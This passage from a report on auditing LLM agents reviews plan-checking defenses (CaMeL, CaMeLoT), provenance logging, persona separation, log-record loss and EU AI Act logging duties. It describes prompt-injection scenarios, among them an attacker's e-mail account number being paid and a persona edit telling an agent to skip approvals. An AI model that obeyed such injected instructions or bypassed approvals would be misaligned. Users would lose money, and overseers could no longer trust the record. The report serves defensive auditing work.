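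The researchers attribute most of the 16 disagreements to CaMeL blocking a plan because of facts known only at run time. That could explain the nine plans that only CaMeLoT passed, but not the seven that only CaMeL passed. Six of those seven were office tasks, where whether most tools' results can be trusted depends on details such as who wrote a calendar entry. CaMeLoT treats such results as untrusted, so it probably blocked some safe plans.

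The test of the security-alert agent used seven rules, one safe plan and seven unsafe variants of that plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules were chosen from those that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT can check but doesn't measure how often it would prevent harm.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, which gives an auditor an explicit statement of what the user authorised. Haiku identified exactly the right set of consequential tools for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. A mistake in the other 12 would give the auditor a wrong account of what the user authorised, and the plan would have to match that account.

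This kind of inspection requires the agent to plan before it acts. An agent that chooses each step after reading the previous result has no complete program to check.

### Reconstruction afterwards

An agent can keep good logs without a separate planner. Shah and Kathrotia's method, which also works with a single agent, adds logging to the ordinary software around the model. That software writes a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world. Tool calls are only one of eight kinds of movement. The others include reading a web page, condensing a long history and passing a task to another agent.

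These records can connect actions to much earlier events. If an agent sends money to an account whose number it saved to memory days before, the record of that save lets an investigator trace the number back to the e-mail it came from.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 multi-step runs. Half contained a planted fault, such as a forged source, a lost user instruction or a reused approval. The table shows how well different logs revealed the faults.

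| What the log covered | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Events in a common industry format, OpenTelemetry | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight movements, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight movements, with a model doing some checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The industry format didn't preserve approvals, so the checker flagged many actions that users had approved. When the researchers removed the links between pieces of information in their own records, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

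Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal. Many of these happen outside tool calls, so a log of tool calls was bound to miss them. The results show that the fields work as intended, but not how much they would help with failures in ordinary use. They acknowledge that their method still needs testing on live systems. The overhead was small, with records averaging 524 bytes and checks by ordinary code typically taking less than a tenth of a millisecond.

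Existing logs often lack basic fields. In one study, researchers replayed recorded agent runs through a rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Companies also keep changing their agents' instructions, which makes old records harder to interpret. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) proposes keeping an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and way of presenting itself) separate from the component that does audited work. The company can then edit the persona freely, while requests for consequential work go through approvals, a filter for confidential data and an audit log.

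Xi tested a pilot system for financial institutions, making five edits to the agent's persona with each of five models. The edits ranged from a change of tone to an instruction to skip approvals, and none led to a new approval or invalidated an old record. Given the same task before and after an edit, the agent used the same tools and needed the same approvals. Some of its wording changed, but it also changed between runs with no edit.

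In a second system, which writes code, the agent's steps stayed the same in all 25 rounds when the persona changed. Xi acknowledges that this follows from the system's design, since the persona's text can't reach those steps. When Xi connected the persona to the steps, the steps changed in all 25 rounds. The checks between the two parts took less than 0.2% of the total time in both systems.

In an older version of the financial system, the persona also didn't affect audited work, but only because nobody had connected the two. No rule kept them apart, so a later change could have connected them without anyone noticing. Xi's records identify the agent but are designed not to refer to its persona, so if the separation failed, they wouldn't show which instructions had influenced the work.

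### What a complete log can't explain

A log can show that the model read an e-mail and then requested a payment, but not how the e-mail affected the request. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several openly available models 450 tasks in which the same statement came from either a trusted or an untrusted source. Changing only the source changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence. Because the action was usually the same either way, a logged action reveals little about whether the model relied on a source it should have ignored. To find out, an investigator has to rerun the decision with something changed, such as the source.

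Even a complete copy of the model's input can omit something that affected its decision. To save time, the server that runs a model may keep intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agents abandoned a course of action and the software deleted the related text from the input. The intermediate results from the deleted text still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

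Separation reduces the number of things that could have influenced an agent's action, but it doesn't explain how they influenced it. In the sample record, the account number could depend only on the request, the program and two e-mails. If the quarantined model had picked an attacker's message instead of the plumber's, the record would show which messages it compared, but not whether it had followed a hidden instruction or made a mistake.

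A detailed log also takes time to interpret. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that even when every event is visible, reviewers must still work out which ones matter for a given conclusion. Their system links an agent's conclusions to the actions and files that support them. They demonstrate it on examples from data analysis and coding.

If a policy is bad, an accurate record proves only that the agent complied with it. Rule 4 in version 7 of the payment policy lets the user approve an account number that came from an e-mail. The user approved the attacker's number, so the record correctly shows that the agent followed the policy. The company can use the record to find every other payment that rule 4 allowed and check those accounts before changing the rule.

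### Missing records

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that ensures the log is complete. Several agents propose changes, but one component decides on all of them, and only that component can write to the log. Each decision produces exactly one entry, which nobody can remove. If the component refuses a proposal, it records which rule the proposal would have broken. The paper proves these properties for the design, but the proof applies to a real system only if the software saves each entry correctly.

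An agent's log can lose records when several processes write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a single-author paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed, measured this loss. When entries arrived one after another, the log covered every action in the test. It lost 9.66% of records with two simultaneous writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing then made each writer wait for exclusive access to the file and confirm that the entry had reached the disk. With this change, the log lost no records in five repetitions at each level of concurrency, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

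Nothing in the log showed these losses. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends counting those lines separately. A hash chain can reveal that someone removed a record, but not that the software never wrote one. For payments, the company can compare the log with the bank's statement, which doesn't depend on the agent's software, but a mailbox search may leave no comparable outside record.

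### The EU's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it reaches the market, and oversee its operation.

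The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. The paragraph reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, requires these systems to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. No equivalent list exists for an agent's tool calls, the origin of its arguments or the version of its policy.

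The duty doesn't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system in use before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

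An agent that pays a household's plumbing bills doesn't appear to fall under any of the listed areas, so the duty to keep these logs probably wouldn't apply to it. The duty would be much more likely to apply to an agent that assesses loan applications.

Article 12 does not require a separate planner or quarantined model. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests meeting the article's requirements with logs of the model's inputs and outputs, records of how developers trained it, and versions of the data they used. A company could do all of this with a single agent.

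*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs aren't enough where people and AI share the work. It calls for records of who had which role, what they delegated and whether anyone exercised oversight. This duty would be stricter, but it would still concern what the company records, not how it divides the agent. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives Europe's standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.
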